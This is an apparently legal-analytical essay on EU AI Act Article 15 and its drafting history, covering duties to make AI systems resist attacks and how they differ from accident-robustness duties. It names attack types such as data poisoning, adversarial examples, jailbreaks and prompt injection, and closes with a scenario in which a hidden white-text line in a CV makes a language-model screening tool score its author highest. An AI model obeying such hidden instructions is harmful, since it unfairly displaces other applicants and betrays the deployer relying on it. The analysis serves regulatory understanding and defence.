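# Legal duties to make AI systems resist attack by malicious third parties

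## Accidents, attacks and the legal terms needed

Several AI laws require companies to protect their AI systems against people who try to break, steal or misuse them. In the European Union, Article 15 of the 2024 AI Act covers AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as the largest language models. Several American states have passed laws with similar duties, and Chinese rules contain numerical thresholds.

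The European texts begin in 2019 with the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group that the European Commission appointed. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, treat those guidelines as the conceptual basis of the Act. A voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models followed the Act in July 2025, and developers can use it to show that they comply. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The American and Chinese rules date from 2024 to 2026.

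Under the Act, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system professionally. A high-risk system is subject to Articles 8 to 15 because of its use. A general-purpose model with systemic risk is one of the most capable general-purpose models and is subject to the extra duties of Article 55.

### Why an attacker changes the arithmetic

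An accident is a failure that nobody intended, caused for example by an error, a fault or an unusual input. An attack is a deliberate attempt to change, steal, disable or misuse a system or model. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender computes a short check value from the message and sends both. The receiver computes the value again and compares the two. If noise has garbled the message, the values will almost certainly differ and the receiver will notice. But someone who deliberately rewrites the message can compute a new check value to match, so the receiver won't detect the change. To prevent this, the sender and receiver need a check value that depends on a secret key.

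A system can protect well against accidents but poorly against attacks, or the reverse. Lin and colleagues mention a self-driving car that is safe in normal conditions but vulnerable to remote hacking, and a medical system that guards its data well but has harmful biases. Each kind of failure can also lead to the other, since a hijacked car can crash and an ordinary flaw can give an attacker a starting point.

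Suppose a system fails on 1 in 100,000 ordinary inputs and people use it a million times a year. It can be expected to fail about 10 times a year. A regulator can compare that figure with the human error rate, weigh it against the benefits, and set a limit on failures.

Now suppose that someone who wants a failure submits 200,000 inputs. Each input has a probability of 0.99999 of passing without one. The probability that all of them pass is 0.99999^200,000, about 0.135, so the attacker finds at least one failure with probability

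1 − (1 − 0.00001)^200,000 ≈ 86%.

This calculation assumes that the attacker draws inputs independently from the same mix as ordinary users, that the failure rate stays constant, that the attacker can recognise a failure, and that nobody detects and blocks the attempts. The last assumption overstates the attacker's chances, because a provider can limit how often one person may try. The first understates them by a wide margin, because a skilled attacker can use each response to decide what to try next and can concentrate on inputs that ordinary users would never submit, which the figure of 1 in 100,000 does not cover. Nolte and colleagues point to images in which small changes to the pixels, often too slight for a person to detect, significantly change a model's output.

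A tenfold improvement helps less against attacks than against accidents. If the failure rate drops to 1 in a million, accidents fall to about one a year. An attacker's chance of success with 200,000 tries falls to about 18%, but with two million tries it is 86% again. Once an attacker finds a failing input, it may well work again, for the attacker and for anyone else who gets it, whereas accidents stay at their yearly rate. The number of tries to expect depends on the threat actor, meaning the type of attacker. Threat actors are described by their skill, money, time and starting access, all of which differ between a bored teenager and an intelligence service.

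The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an average-case estimate, meaning a failure rate measured on inputs from ordinary use or from a fixed test set. Such estimates are hard to obtain even for accidents. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, testers need roughly 300,000 independent test inputs without a failure. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) work through the case of a driverless regional train and consider the number of samples that a conservative approach needs impractically high. They propose instead to divide the problem into specific conditions, such as fog or heavy rain, and to set a pass-or-fail criterion for the software's resistance to each. This is a sensible way to deal with weather, because how often fog occurs does not depend on where the software is weak.

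Ideally, a system would have a worst-case guarantee against attackers, meaning that no input within a stated range, however chosen, causes the failure. An example would be a guarantee that no change of up to 1% in any pixel makes a classifier misread a given photograph of a stop sign. This holds however skilled the attacker is, but only for inputs within the range. A provider who reports that 10,000 known attacks all failed has offered a weaker assurance, an average-case estimate over those attacks. A legal rule that sets a maximum error rate on a fixed test set therefore addresses accidents, and a system can satisfy it and still fail against a competent attacker.

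### The attacks that the laws name

The usual reference for definitions is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the American standards institute NIST. It has no legal force. Seven kinds of attack matter for the laws.

- Data poisoning: the attacker controls part of the data from which a model learns, and uses it to plant errors or hidden behaviour.
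- Model poisoning: the attacker interferes with the model itself, through its parameters or the training process.
- Adversarial examples: these are inputs that someone has altered so that a finished model misclassifies them or misbehaves. In one well-known case a vision system took stop signs for speed limit signs. Lawyers and engineers also call the use of such inputs model evasion.
- Confidentiality attacks: the attacker extracts information about the training data or the model, for instance whether a particular person's record was among the data.
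- Jailbreaks: a user finds an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, the measures that stop it from helping with harmful requests.
- Prompt injection: someone hides instructions in content that a model will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, in order to change what the model does. The model's user is then often the victim.
- Theft of weights: the weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so whoever copies them has the model. A thief can also retrain it to strip out its safeguards.

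The first four appear in Article 15, in a list that Nolte and colleagues read as open-ended. Recital 115, which belongs to the rules on general-purpose models, refers to jailbreaks and the theft of weights as "circumvention of safety measures" and "model theft". Neither passage names prompt injection. Recital 115 also covers accidental leakage of a model, although it is the passage most concerned with attackers.

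Engineers and lawyers can mean different things by a "robust" system. Vassilev and colleagues describe the ability to withstand attacks as a property "often known as robustness", and they leave ordinary inaccuracy out of their taxonomy because no adversary causes it. In Article 15, however, robustness concerns errors and faults, and the ability to withstand attacks falls under cybersecurity. "Resistance to attack" is a safer phrase for how well a system keeps working as intended when someone tries to defeat it.

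### How EU product law works

The AI Act is product legislation and follows the same framework as the EU's rules for machinery, toys and medical devices. This framework, called the New Legislative Framework, divides the work between legislators, standards bodies, manufacturers and authorities. Its components include legal requirements, product standards, conformity assessment, the CE mark and market surveillance, according to *Updated guidance on implementation of EU product rules* from BSI, the British standards body.

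The European Union's AI Act sets a binding but general cybersecurity requirement for high-risk AI systems. According to Recital 46, one of the Act's introductory paragraphs, these systems should reach the market only if they meet certain mandatory requirements, including an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity. The Act does not define that level by a number or a test.

The detail comes from technical standards, which European standardisation bodies draft at the Commission's request. A standard is harmonised once the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal. Manufacturers can then use it to demonstrate compliance, according to the British government's guidance *Using harmonised standards for placing CE marked products in Great Britain* (2025). Products that follow the standard have a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume they comply unless someone shows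 otherwise. Standards are voluntary, and a provider may prove compliance another way, usually at greater expense. The standards for AI have been prepared late, which the European Union gives as one reason for its 2026 amendments.

Before sale, a product must be checked against the requirements in a conformity assessment. Depending on the product, the manufacturer does this alone or with an independent organisation called a notified body. Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, a product does not need a notified body merely because it contains a high-risk AI system.

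After sale, market surveillance authorities take over. They can demand information, inspect premises, impose fines and order a product off the market. For most AI systems these are national authorities, but the Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. General-purpose models have a separate chapter in the Act, and the Commission alone supervises them.

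The Commission's "Blue Guide" is the usual reference for how EU product rules fit together. It is not legally binding but is key to interpreting the rules, according to *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022) from ICAEW, the English accountants' institute.

The framework developed around hazards that change little over time. A gas appliance that passes its assessment will be used with much the same gas in much the same kitchens five years later. An AI system that passes, however, may face an attack that nobody had thought of when it was tested, even if the system itself has not changed. The Act makes some allowance for this. Providers must manage risk continuously and keep performance consistent over the system's lifecycle. Their measures should also take into account "the generally acknowledged state of the art on AI", according to the text reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital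 64* page. The state of the art is the level of technique against which the law measures a precaution. Because that level changes, a defence that is sufficient one year can become insufficient a few years later.

### Results, reasonable measures and recitals

A duty of result requires a person to bring about a stated outcome, and the person breaches it by failing to do so. A duty of care requires a person to take the measures that a competent and careful person would take, and a bad outcome is little evidence of a breach by itself. French lawyers call these *obligation de résultat* and *obligation de moyens*. Their textbook examples are the carrier, who must bring passengers to their destination unharmed, and the doctor, who must treat patients carefully but does not promise a cure.

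An attacker may need 200,000 tries to find an input that makes an AI system fail. If the provider owed a pure duty of result, to build a system that withstands attack, it is in breach however much it spent on defence. If it owed a duty of care, breach depends on which attacks it could have foreseen, what it tested, what its competitors were doing, and whether it let one person try 200,000 times. Taken literally, a duty of result demands a worst-case guarantee against attack. Nolte and colleagues argue that nobody can expect this of a complex model, because it is impossible to anticipate every type of attack and attackers keep adapting to the defences they meet. A provider can meet a duty of care, but it can slide into collecting evidence of effort, and it is hard for an outsider to tell a careful provider from one that merely keeps good records.

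Legislators mostly choose something in between. Article 15 is worded like a duty of result, since high-risk systems "shall" be resilient. The word "appropriate" softens the duty, as do the risk management rules, which let the provider leave a residual risk (one that remains after protective measures) if it is acceptable. A successful attack is therefore evidence against the provider but does not settle the case.

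The 2026 amendments contain a purer duty to take measures. They prohibit AI systems that generate intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, and also systems where such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards in place. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get round them. On this wording, one jailbreak that nobody can repeat would not put a provider in breach. But compliance still depends partly on results, because safeguards must work "demonstrably", and a provider who installed every customary filter but cannot show that the filters work has not met the test.

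That explanation of "adequate" is in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and give the reasons for them. Recitals are not strictly binding and cannot override the words of an article, but Nolte and colleagues note that they have been highly authoritative in the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. They matter more than usual for resistance to attack because they contain so much of the detail. Article 55 requires only "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the largest models, while Recital 115 mentions stolen models and circumvented safeguards. A provider who had done nothing about jailbreaks could argue that the article never mentions them, but a court would probably read the article in the light of the recital and reject the argument.

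## 2019 to 2024: how the EU's drafts separated attacks from robustness

Article 15 of the AI Act treats attacks on high-risk systems as a cybersecurity matter, but Recital 27 puts attempts to tamper with a system under robustness. This inconsistency arose during drafting. In 2019 and 2020, the EU's policy documents put errors and attacks under a single heading. The Commission separated them in April 2021, and a parliamentary committee later rewrote the two parts differently.

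### One heading for errors and attacks

An expert group presented the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. One of its requirements was "technical robustness and safety", which PANELFIT, a European project on data protection in research, breaks down into four components: resilience to attack and security; a fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; and reliability and reproducibility. The guidelines thus treated resistance to attack as part of robustness. Nolte and colleagues point out that the group did not mention cybersecurity under this principle. Its definition of technical robustness also suits accidents better than attacks, because it describes systems that minimise "unintentional and unexpected harm", whereas an attacker intends the harm. Only a further reference to preventing "unacceptable harm" seems wide enough to cover attackers.

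PANELFIT's *Checklist*, which follows the same structure, shows how this can go wrong. Under the heading on resilience to attack, it has organisations assess which attacks could work against their system, but also verify how the system behaves in "unexpected situations and environments". A developer can meet the second requirement by driving an autonomous car through fog and hail, without testing any attacks.

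The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI sketched possible rules for high-risk applications, including a group of requirements titled "Robustness and accuracy". Systems should be accurate, or at least correctly reflect their level of accuracy, and their outcomes should be reproducible. They should deal adequately with errors and inconsistencies, and be resilient against both "overt attacks" and subtler attempts to manipulate data or algorithms. For all of these requirements, developers should take "all reasonable measures" to minimise the risk of harm, a duty of care that applied to accidents and attacks alike.

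The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre in Cambridge, proposed in its *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* to interpret robustness as whether a system "in fact" deals adequately with errors (safety) and attacks (security). The centre kept "robustness" as the single word for both, but wanted regulators to check each of them, and to look at how the system performs as well as at the developer's precautions.

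### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

According to Nolte and colleagues, the Commission's proposal for the AI Act was the first official document to distinguish between accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to assign attacks to cybersecurity. Paragraph 3 of the proposed Article 15 covered errors, faults and inconsistencies, while paragraph 4 covered attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

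The Commission covered accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs but used the same words for both: systems "shall be resilient". It dropped the White Paper's "reasonable measures" and gave both duties the form they still have in Article 15, which is close to a duty of result.

The Commission also failed to separate attacks from robustness in the recitals. Recital 50 described "technical robustness" as resilience against errors and faults "as well as against malicious actions". Recital 51 then discussed malicious third parties again, under cybersecurity, so an attack with poisoned training data would have belonged under both.

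Early reactions were favourable. Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly (2022), in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity*, studied the security of automated legal decisions and found the proposed rules clear and "well aligned with best practice". They expected enforcement to be the main problem. But from Article 15 they quote only the general first paragraph and the paragraph on errors, so their approval is weak evidence about the paragraph on attacks.

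### What Parliament's industry committee changed

In June 2022 the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy sent its amendments to the two committees leading work on the proposal. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022) prints the Commission's wording beside the committee's. The table shows both, along with the wording the institutions later agreed on, taken from Algolia's *Article 15*, a copy that predates the final edit. In that edit the accident paragraph became Article 15(4) and the attack paragraph became Article 15(5).

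| | Commission, April 2021 | Industry committee, June 2022 | Agreed text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors: standard | "shall be resilient" | "as resilient as possible" | "as resilient as possible" |
| Errors: measures | Redundancy, such as backups | Redundancy, and "technical and organisational measures" | As in the committee's version |
| Attacks: standard | "shall be resilient" | "shall be resilient" | "shall be resilient" |
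| Attacks: what the attacker tries to alter | Use or performance | Use, behaviour, outputs or performance | Use, outputs or performance |
| Attacks: purpose of the technical solutions | Prevent and control | Prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control | As in the committee's version |
| Attacks: what the list names | Data poisoning, adversarial examples, model flaws | Also model poisoning, model evasion and confidentiality attacks | As in the committee's version |

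Most of the changes match the committee's amendments, down to a grammatical slip. The Commission had written "as regards attempts". The committee wrote "as regards to attempts", and that phrase also appears in the agreed text, before the final edit changed it to "against attempts". This is good evidence of where the words came from, but weaker evidence of who insisted on them. The Council of the EU (2022), which represents the national governments, adopted its position that December, and the full European Parliament (2023) voted on 14 June 2023. The institutions then negotiated the final version in private.

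The drafting history suggests that the committee meant "as resilient as possible" to relax the rule, although Nolte and colleagues read it as a stricter standard than plain "resilient". The committee's rapporteur, Eva Maydell, wanted "high but realistic standards". In the same opinion, the committee weakened the Commission's demand that training data be "free of errors and complete" to "best possible efforts" to make the data relevant, representative and appropriately vetted for errors. "As resilient as possible" looks like a similar concession to the fact that every system has faults. If so, the committee made the concession for accidents but not for attacks, although providers are even less able to guarantee success against attacks. The committee gave no reason for this amendment, so its intention remains an inference.

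Adding "outputs" closed a gap in the 2021 wording, which covered only attempts to alter a system's use or performance. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. Suppose a hiring tool ranks 50,000 applicants, and one of them hides text in her CV that moves her to the top. The tool still does its job for nearly everyone, so under the 2021 wording its provider could have argued that nobody had altered its use or performance. The 2024 wording covers this attack because the manipulated ranking is an output.

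Another gap remained because the paragraph's opening sentence still covers only attempts to *alter* a system, although the committee added confidentiality attacks to the list of threats. Someone who works out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data alters nothing. The Commission's Recital 51 referred more broadly to attempts to "compromise their security properties", which would have covered this case, but neither the committee nor the later negotiators moved that phrase into the article. A provider would struggle to use the mismatch as a defence, since the list expressly names confidentiality attacks.

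Casarosa (2024), in *The risk of unreliable standards*, objected that Article 15 covers only the training of a model and neglects attacks on systems already in use, such as extracting a model by observing its predictions. This objection goes too far for the agreed text, which also lists adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks.

Casarosa's argument about the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is better supported. The committee had added two paragraphs to Article 15. One gave national measurement and benchmarking authorities a part in working out how to measure accuracy and robustness, and the other involved ENISA in emerging cybersecurity issues. Parliament wanted a direct dialogue between ENISA and the Act's board of national representatives, but the negotiators dropped it, and Casarosa regrets that the agency now has only a seat on an advisory forum. The measurement paragraph survived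 in a different form, under which the Commission is to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". The article therefore expressly provides for measuring how systems cope with accidents, but covers resistance to attack only as one of those other metrics.

The committee also failed to get its principle of "security by design and by default" adopted. In the accident paragraph, it had proposed protecting systems that keep learning after sale against "malicious manipulation of inputs". The negotiators left this out and kept only the rule on feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. The data poisoning clause in the attack paragraph probably covers such manipulation anyway, if "training dataset" includes what a system learns from its users.

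### The remnant in Recital 27

Recital 27 of the final Act refers back to the principles of the 2019 guidelines and includes, under technical robustness, resilience against attempts "to alter the use or performance of the AI system". Nolte and colleagues regard this as an apparent remnant of the earlier drafting. The recital follows the 2019 structure, but "use or performance" is the Commission's 2021 wording, from before "outputs" was added. The legislators did revise the old Recital 50, and its successor, Recital 75, confines technical robustness to errors, faults and similar limitations.

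A person harmed by an attack could argue from Recital 27 that robustness includes resistance to attack, so providers must make their systems "as resilient as possible" against attackers too, and must take organisational measures to that end. A court would be unlikely to accept this, because Article 15 has a separate paragraph on attacks, a recital cannot override it, and Recital 27 summarises a set of ethical principles rather than explaining the article. The recital might carry more weight where "robustness" appears without "cybersecurity" beside it, as in the rule on benchmarks. Anyone who wants the Commission to develop benchmarks for resistance to attack could cite Recital 27 to support a wide reading of that rule.

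### A wider definition in the Cybersecurity Act

The AI Act does not define cybersecurity, but the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which set up a system of European security certificates, does. It defines cybersecurity as the activities necessary to protect network and information systems, their users and other affected persons from cyber threats. A cyber threat is "any potential circumstance, event or action" that could damage or disrupt those systems or otherwise harm them or the people concerned, so the definition does not require an attacker. Nolte and colleagues point to Article 51 of the Cybersecurity Act, whose security objectives for certificates expressly include protection against accidental as well as unauthorised loss of data.

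If a power cut shuts down an AI system that ranks emergency calls by urgency, the Cybersecurity Act treats the power cut as a cyber threat whether a storm or a saboteur caused it. Article 15 of the AI Act treats the failure as a matter of robustness if a storm caused it and of cybersecurity if a saboteur did, and it sets different standards for the two in separate paragraphs. In the first hours after the failure, the operator may not know which standard applies.

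The difference in definitions matters because the AI Act relies on the older law. Under Article 42(2), a high-risk system with a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. Nolte and colleagues take this as a sign that the older, wider definition also applies in the AI Act, which would require providers to treat accidents under both paragraphs. The narrower reading seems better, because Article 15(5) refers to "unauthorised third parties", which does not fit accidents such as storms. Under that reading, however, a provider can earn part of a certificate with flood protection and backups, which have little to do with Article 15(5), while the certificate may not cover adversarial examples at all. Article 42(2) prevents the worst gaps by limiting the presumption to what the certificate covers,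 but only if an authority compares the certificate with Article 15(5) point by point.

### The older model of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law of 2016, has no such split and covers accidents and attacks under one standard. PANELFIT's *Resilience to attack and security* cites Article 32 of the GDPR in discussing attacks on AI, because the article requires "appropriate technical and organizational measures" to keep personal data secure. The controller, who decides why and how to process the data, and any processor, who handles it on the controller's behalf, must ensure a level of security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost, and the nature and purposes of the processing. The article mentions measures such as encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular security testing. The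 risks include accidental or unlawful loss or disclosure of data. The GDPR's standard is close to the "reasonable measures" of the White Paper.

Organisational measures are the rules and habits of the people who work on a system, such as who may change the training data, whether a second person must approve the change, and who reads the security logs. The Commission's 2021 text did not mention them for errors or attacks. The industry committee added them for errors only. For attacks, both the committee and the final Act kept the Commission's "technical solutions".

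One explanation for the omission is that the GDPR regulates organisations while the AI Act regulates products, and a manufacturer can build a filter into a product but not well-trained staff. This is less convincing because the accident paragraph requires organisational measures for the same products. The omission is also odd because an attacker who wants to poison training data may find it easier to bribe a contractor who labels the data than to break into a server, and the best defence may be a rule that nobody works on the data alone.

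Ludvigsen and colleagues made a related criticism in the same month as the committee's opinion, but of automated legal decisions and a separate cybersecurity law then in preparation. They argued that resilience needs legislation, redundancy and people who can take over in an emergency, as well as "technical or engineering based solutions".

The gap is smaller in practice than the wording implies. The committee's additions to the attack paragraph, "detect, respond to, resolve", describe work that software alone can rarely do. Elsewhere, the Act requires providers to run a risk management system, which is an organisational measure. A hiring or credit-scoring tool processes personal data, so Article 32 of the GDPR applies alongside the AI Act. The omission matters most for systems that use little or no personal data, such as those that control industrial machinery or the water supply.

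## 2024: what Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Article 15 has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Paragraphs 2 and 3 concern measuring and declaring performance. Paragraph 4 covers accidents and paragraph 5 covers attacks. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the 2026 amendments postponed the article but did not change its wording.

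### Who owes the duty

Article 15 places its requirements on the system ("High-risk AI systems shall be resilient"), but Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting them. An employer that has a hiring tool built for its own use and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer, so Article 15 binds it too. Providers outside the EU have the same duties if they sell their systems in the EU or if people there use the output. Open-source developers also have these duties once they put a system on the market for a high-risk use.

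Many high-risk systems contain a model that another company made. The provider of the finished system is responsible for all of it, and the model's maker has separate duties if the model is general-purpose. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Without these, the provider could hardly test how the model reacts to attacks. The rule exempts free open-source components other than general-purpose models, so a provider that uses exempt components must get the information itself.

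Deployers owe no duty under Article 15, but they must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. Article 13 requires those instructions to state the level of cybersecurity the provider has tested and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A provider that does not disclose a known weakness can therefore breach Article 13 even where the weakness itself does not breach Article 15.

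### The accident paragraph

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its environment. Recital 75 also lists "unexpected situations". Providers must take technical and organisational measures, and the technical ones may include backups and fail-safe plans. The recital gives as an example of a fail-safe plan a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when it detects certain anomalies.

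Both measures work much less well against attackers. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses and the provider adds an independent backup with the same failure rate, both will fail together about once in a million uses. But if the backup runs a copy of the same model, an input designed to fool one copy will also fool the other, so the backup gives no protection against it. A fail-safe can even help an attacker, because if a system stops when it receives abnormal inputs, anyone who can send it such inputs can stop it at will. A provider that has done everything paragraph 4 suggests may therefore have done little to meet paragraph 5.

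### The attack paragraph, phrase by phrase

Paragraph 5 first requires systems to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Because the duty covers attempts, a provider can breach it without a successful attack. If an authority's testers can easily break a system, the provider may be in breach even if no outsider has tried.

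The Act does not define "unauthorised third parties". Recital 76, which explains the paragraph, refers to "malicious" third parties, and Nolte and colleagues use that word when quoting the paragraph itself. A security researcher who breaks into a system uninvited to expose its faults is unauthorised but hardly malicious. Since a recital cannot override an article, the system should withstand the researcher's attack too.

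An attacker can alter a system's use by turning it to another purpose, its outputs by changing particular results, and its performance by making it work worse, for instance by flooding it with requests until it stops responding. Nolte and colleagues also count the theft of model weights among the threats that paragraph 5 addresses. Their reading fits the paragraph's opening sentence badly, because copying a model does not alter the system, and it depends on the later mention of "confidentiality attacks".

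The Act does not define a vulnerability. Nolte and colleagues define it as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, following CVE, the American catalogue of software vulnerabilities. This definition helps distinguish attacks from ordinary lies. A borrower who overstates his income to a credit-scoring system changes its output but exploits no weakness in it, since the same lie would also have fooled a bank clerk. He would be exploiting a weakness if he added an extra comma to his address because he had discovered that it raised his score.

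Paragraph 5 has special rules for "AI specific vulnerabilities". To identify them, Nolte and colleagues propose imagining that the AI model is replaced with fixed rules written by people. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is specific to AI. The comma trick is specific to AI under this test, because fixed rules for scoring income and debts would ignore the comma. A stolen administrator password is not, because the thief could get in either way.

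The paragraph next requires technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and Nolte and colleagues point out that only harm to health, safety and fundamental rights counts, not a provider's own commercial losses. The probability of an attack depends on who would gain from it and what resources it would take, so a provider that relies only on past incidents will underestimate it for a system that nobody has yet had a reason to attack. Nolte and colleagues prefer to read "relevant circumstances" as every known and foreseeable circumstance that could affect cybersecurity, a meaning they take from the rule on instructions, though the phrase could also mean only those circumstances important for a particular purpose.

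Recital 77 extends the security assessment to fundamental rights for products that also fall under the EU's general cybersecurity law for connected products, according to the copy on the website of DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. Besides stolen data and downtime, a manufacturer would have to consider whether an attacker could, for example, make a system reject applicants from one district.

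The final part of Article 15(5) lists attacks on AI-specific vulnerabilities that technical solutions must address "where appropriate". For example, a provider that trains a model once, on its own data, need not defend it against users who feed it false data later. But the phrase qualifies only the list, so a provider that leaves out defences against adversarial examples because it considers none good enough must still deliver a resilient system. It should also record its reasons, because Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance.

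The list ends with "model flaws", which are not attacks. Nolte and colleagues find no established equivalent of the term in machine-learning research. In software, a flaw usually means a programming error, whereas the attacks on the list often succeed against models that work as their developers built them. Nolte and colleagues propose limiting the term to flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. This distinguishes paragraph 4 from paragraph 5 reasonably well. A credit-scoring model that loses accuracy when names contain accents has a fault under paragraph 4. A model that treats a blank income field as a very high income also has a fault under paragraph 4, but applicants can exploit it by leaving the field blank, so it is a model flaw under paragraph 5 as well.

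### Which standard is stricter

Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against accidents and "resilient" against attacks, a difference that lawyers can read in opposite ways. Nolte and colleagues consider the accident standard stricter. They see paragraph 1 as a general principle that paragraph 4 makes specific, so the "appropriate" level of robustness against accidents is the highest possible one. They argue that errors and faults are mainly within the provider's control, which justifies a higher duty of care, while outsiders' attacks are less controllable and justify a "(slightly) lower" one.

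On the opposite reading, "as possible" weakens a duty, because a provider whose system fails can argue that nobody could have done better. "Shall be resilient" lacks that qualification, so it imposes an unqualified duty of result. Article 10 gives this reading some support by requiring training data to be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", where the qualification clearly weakens the demand. The drafting history also supports it to some extent, since Parliament's industry committee added "as possible" to a paragraph that had simply required resilience.

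The argument from control is also weaker than it looks. Paragraph 4 expressly covers faults in the environment and faults that arise from interaction with people, and a provider has little control over fog or a hurried nurse's typing errors. But some attacks depend on things the provider does control, such as who may add to the training data or how many queries one account may send.

However, the strict reading of paragraph 5 has bigger problems. Resilience is a matter of degree, and a resilient person can fall ill and recover. Paragraph 5 also requires measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks, which would be pointless if no attack could succeed. Paragraph 1 requires only an appropriate level of cybersecurity, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* ties that level to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. A literal duty of result would also keep nearly every system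 with a complex model off the market.

On the wording alone, a provider must show that it could not have done more to protect the system against accidents, but only that its protection against attacks was in proportion to the risk. For a system that can do little harm, the accident standard is stricter, because it seems to require an expensive extra safeguard that the attack standard would not. For a dangerous system, the attack standard may be stricter. Suppose the best known defence stops nine out of ten attempts to tamper with the scans that a cancer-detection system reads. A provider that uses it has made the system as resilient as possible, but a court could still find that one success in ten is not "appropriate" to the risk of a missed tumour, and that the provider should not have sold the system.

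### How Articles 8 and 9 bear on both standards

Articles 8 and 9 apply to accidents and attacks alike, and they remove most of this difference. Article 8 requires compliance that takes into account the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A provider can therefore lower what the law expects by describing a narrower use. But if it advertises a tool as a replacement for the first interview, it cannot rely on instructions that describe a filing aid.

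A defence probably counts as "generally acknowledged" once most competitors have installed it, but not when a single research group published it last month. Attackers can use a new technique on the day it appears, so a system can meet the legal standard for a time while failing against an attack that specialists already know. Article 9 requires providers to review their risk management regularly, which should shorten that time, but it sets no deadline.

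Article 9 prescribes the steps of risk management:

- The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
- It estimates those risks, and also the risks under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
- It evaluates further risks that come to light after the sale.
- It adopts measures against the risks of intended use.

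An attack can be a risk of a system's intended use. A hospital that runs its cancer-detection system properly is using it as intended, even if an outsider tampers with the scans. This matters because the duty to adopt measures in the last step refers only to risks of intended use.

The measures must eliminate or reduce the risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The provider must then mitigate the risks it cannot eliminate, inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. The remaining risk from each hazard, and the remaining risk overall, must be acceptable. The phrase "technically feasible" brings the standard for resisting attacks close to "as resilient as possible". But the acceptability test prevents a provider from selling a dangerous system merely because nobody knows how to make a better one. The test also covers accidents, so if the cancer-detection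 system misread one scan in ten by accident, the provider could not defend it by saying that it was as resilient as possible.

The two standards mostly converge. Nolte and colleagues are probably right that the wording is stricter on accidents for most systems, but the difference will rarely decide a case. Who decides whether a risk is acceptable is likely to matter more, and Article 9 does not say who does. The provider decides before the sale, and an authority may disagree afterwards.

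Article 9(3) limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Prompt injection should still be covered, even if a provider argues that nobody can prevent it completely, because the provision also mentions mitigation and a provider can usually make an attack harder. The limit makes more sense for risks that only others can reduce, such as a deployer's staff sharing passwords.

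Measures against attacks can also make accidents more likely. Nolte and colleagues report that some researchers have found that training a model to withstand attacks lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs, while others believe a model can achieve both. If the cancer-detection system's accuracy fell from 94% to 91%, it would misread 300 more scans in every 10,000 to protect against an attack that might never happen. Article 9 requires "an appropriate balance" between the requirements, and Annex IV requires the provider to document any trade-offs, but neither specifies how to strike that balance.

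### An instruction hidden in a CV

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for an accounting job. It uses a screening tool it has bought, in which a language model scores each CV from 0 to 100, and the tool passes the top 20 to a recruiter. One applicant adds a line in white text on the white page, telling the model to give this candidate the highest score. The tool extracts the hidden line with the rest of the text, and the model follows the instruction. A CV that would have ranked 150th now ranks first, and the applicant who would have ranked 20th is no longer passed to the recruiter.

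The tool is a high-risk system because Annex III lists systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". Article 6 exempts some systems with a minor role, such as a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. Scoring a person's suitability for a job from personal data is profiling. The software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

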